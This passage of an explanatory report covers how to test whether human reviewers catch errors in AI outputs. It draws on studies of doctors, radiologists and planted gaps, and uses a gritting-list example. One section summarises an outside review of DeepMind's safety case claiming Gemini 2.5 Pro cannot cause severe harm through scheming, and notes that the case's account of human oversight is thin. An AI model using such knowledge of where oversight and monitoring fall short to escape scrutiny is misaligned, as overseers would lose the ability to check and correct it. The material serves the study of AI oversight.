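Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it is unclear how good the reviewers were. One system made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 of the planted errors, but nobody checked how many of its other comments were right. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both detection and false alarms for a similar tool. The tool caught 60% of 90 planted errors, and human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 possible errors it reported in 60 published papers.

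### What doctors missed in AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors each reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation, and four of the drafts were faulty. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two left out something urgent. One missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had classic signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

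At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Fox and colleagues, who compare the doctors with AI judges, note that the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. With only two drafts of each kind, the study couldn't have detected a modest difference between the two rates.

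These omissions were probably easier to catch than most framing gaps. The patient's message described the symptoms, so a doctor who read it carefully had the missing fact, while the roads manager gets no similar message about pedestrians.

The doctors' opinions of the drafts did little to reveal the problem. Afterwards, 95% called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them and 75% thought they were safe to use. A hospital that tested a disclosure by asking doctors whether they liked it could easily choose one that only raises their confidence.

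The study didn't compare doctors who had a warning with doctors who didn't, so it provides a baseline but can't show whether a disclosure would help. Catch rates may also be lower in ordinary work, where serious errors may be rarer than the study's four in 18 drafts. Biro and colleagues suspected that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

A test should give reviewers time to come to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

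### How many gaps to plant

Suppose reviewers catch 25% of gaps without a disclosure, roughly as the doctors did, and the town hopes that its notice will raise this to 50%. The number of planted gaps that each group needs to review is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average, 37.5%. The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% significance level, which means that a useless notice would appear to make a difference in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test would detect a real improvement of this size four times out of five. With these rates,

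n = (1.96 × 0.685 + 0.84 × 0.661)² ÷ 0.0625 ≈ 57.6

so each group needs 58 planted gaps. The third agent interface study had 24 wrong answers for each display, which is too few to detect even a doubling of this kind reliably.

Detecting a smaller improvement, such as from 25% to 35%, would require far more gaps, 329 per group. The test also needs complete lists to measure false alarms. Distinguishing a false alarm rate of 10% from one of 27% would require 81 complete lists per group.

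The formula assumes that the reviews are independent, but one person's results tend to be alike because some reviewers are more careful than others. If each reviewer sees m planted gaps and the correlation between one person's results is r, the tester should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With four gaps each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, so each group needs 93 reviews of planted gaps, or 24 reviewers. Results on the same gap also tend to be alike. The 20 doctors made 80 decisions about faulty drafts, but these covered only four drafts, and a different four might have given quite different results.

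A more realistic test, in which most lists have no gap, needs more lists. If only one list in 20 has a gap, 58 gaps require 1,160 lists per group. The town could spread these over normal work, as long as somebody restores each missing street to its list before the lorries leave.

### What reviewers need to know

A test can also go wrong because reviewers don't know what counts as a good decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experiment can show that people decided badly only if it specifies the possible states of the world, the possible actions, a rule that scores each action in each state, and a model of how the information people see relates to the true state. Participants must also learn enough of this to work out the best choice in principle. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's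 AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

Hullman and colleagues give an invented example in which people decide whether to book flights with help from a model that predicts delays. Participants lose 50 cents for each wrong choice, and those who see explanations follow more of the model's bad advice. But nobody tells them how often flights are delayed, and they can't tell exactly what the model's confidence figure means. Even a perfectly rational person couldn't work out the best choice, so the result doesn't establish that people rely on the model too much.

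In the gritting test, reviewers should know that they can add streets to the list, that they lose 100 points for unsalted ice and 50 for wasted salt, and roughly how often the lists have gaps. The tester should use the same points to pay reviewers and to analyse the results. Otherwise, one reviewer may flag everything because extra salt seems harmless, while another flags almost nothing because their own town is short of money.

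Some researchers leave such details out to make an experiment more realistic. Jessica Hullman argues in a blog post that this is a mistake, because people have different goals and beliefs in an experiment than at work, and fill in the missing details in their own ways. But telling reviewers about the gaps probably makes them more alert, which is another reason to expect lower catch rates in practice.

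The tester should also judge a decision by what the reviewer knew rather than by what happened that night. When water is running across Mill Lane, salting it is the right decision, even on the one evening in ten when no ice forms.

When reviewers do fall short of the best choice, the framework divides the loss into four parts, which call for different remedies.

| Source of loss | What it would look like on Mill Lane |
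|---|---|
| Prior beliefs | The reviewer starts out believing that ice almost never forms there. |
| Receiving the information | The reviewer overlooks the notice or misreads it. |
| Updating | The reviewer reads that ice formed 9 times in 10 but raises their estimate only from 20% to 30%. |
| Choosing | The reviewer puts the chance of ice at 90% and still leaves the lane off the list. |

Asking reviewers to estimate the chance of ice as well as make a decision helps to distinguish those who overlooked the notice from those who read it but didn't believe it. A better layout might help the first group, but it won't help the second.

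Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulating an ideal decision-maker before recruiting anyone. A notice about whether the sky is clear was worth nothing under the original penalties, so the town could use a simulation to rule it out without testing it on people.

### Outside reviewers

Testers can only plant gaps they have already thought of. Outside reviewers may find gaps that nobody inside the organisation has considered. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In the safety case under review, which Google DeepMind had published, the company argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals.

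Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the document for three months, or roughly four person-months. They first read it separately and noted their concerns, so that they wouldn't all follow the first person to speak. They then checked what the case covered and which decision it was meant to support, and wrote their own description of the system and their own analysis of how it could cause harm. They went through the argument step by step, looking for reasons it might fail, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the original conclusion.

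Much of what they found was context the document left out. The case applied to "internal deployment", but didn't specify which teams would use the model or for what. It was unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The argument relied on human oversight, but the document didn't adequately explain what that oversight involved in practice, so a reader couldn't tell whether people would have time to check the model's output.

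The reviewers also found little support for the case's assumption that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The evidence cited was "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the document. They offered counterexamples, including a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which led to 45 minutes of unintended orders and a loss of more than $460 million without anyone needing to be stealthy.

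The reviewers held the document to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research. They had limited contact with DeepMind, so the company may have some of the missing information. Barrett and colleagues point out that with closer contact they could have asked for it early and saved some work.

Without an answer key, a team of overseers can't know what it missed. A developer could test how thorough the team is by planting a few gaps in the document it reviews and revealing them at the end.

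### Reading time and alert fatigue

Every disclosure takes time to read. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per message, but cautions that reviewing them may offset the gain. The town's notice about water on the road is about 80 words long and takes roughly 20 seconds to read, so a notice of that length on every draft could use up all the time saved. The drafts may save little time to begin with, since Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations in which the drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing.

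The roads manager can spare the time more easily than somebody who approves 300 outputs a day. Twenty seconds on 100 cold evenings comes to about half an hour each winter, which is well worth spending to prevent one broken wrist. At twenty seconds each, notices on 300 outputs would take 100 minutes a day.

Alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because most don't matter, is harder to measure. The available evidence mostly concerns related problems. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which incorrect alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make people more likely to accept a computer's output without checking it. Gaube and colleagues add that people are bad at staying alert during long periods of passive monitoring,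 and that productivity targets can reward them for approving things quickly. None of this shows how soon people stop reading a notice that is accurate but usually irrelevant.

The town could measure this by planting gaps throughout the winter and comparing catch rates in November and February. It would also need a comparison group that doesn't get the notice over the same months, because managers may also improve with practice or get more tired. It should also record how long each review takes.

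### What an overseer needs in order to act

If the notice doesn't improve decisions, its wording may not be the cause. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for noticing a problem and two for acting on it.

| Condition | Question for the town |
|---|---|
| The information is available | Does the notice reach the manager before she approves the list? |
| The overseer detects it | Does she see it among everything else on the page? |
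| The overseer interprets it correctly | Does she realise that the water on Mill Lane is the kind of fact it describes? |
| The overseer is able to intervene | Does she have the authority to add a street, and is she willing to use it? |
| An intervention is feasible | Are the lorries still at the depot, with enough salt? |

If any of the first three conditions fails, the catch rate will be low. If either of the last two fails, reviewers will catch gaps but not correct them, as in the invented results for the disclosure that people can't act on. A test with managers from other towns could miss this second problem, because anyone can add a street on paper. So the town should also run the test with its own manager, at six o'clock, with the real lorries and depot.

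Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two people shared the oversight role, so each might leave a problem to the other. These trials showed that the template can expose weak arrangements, but they didn't measure whether fixing those arrangements helped overseers catch more errors.
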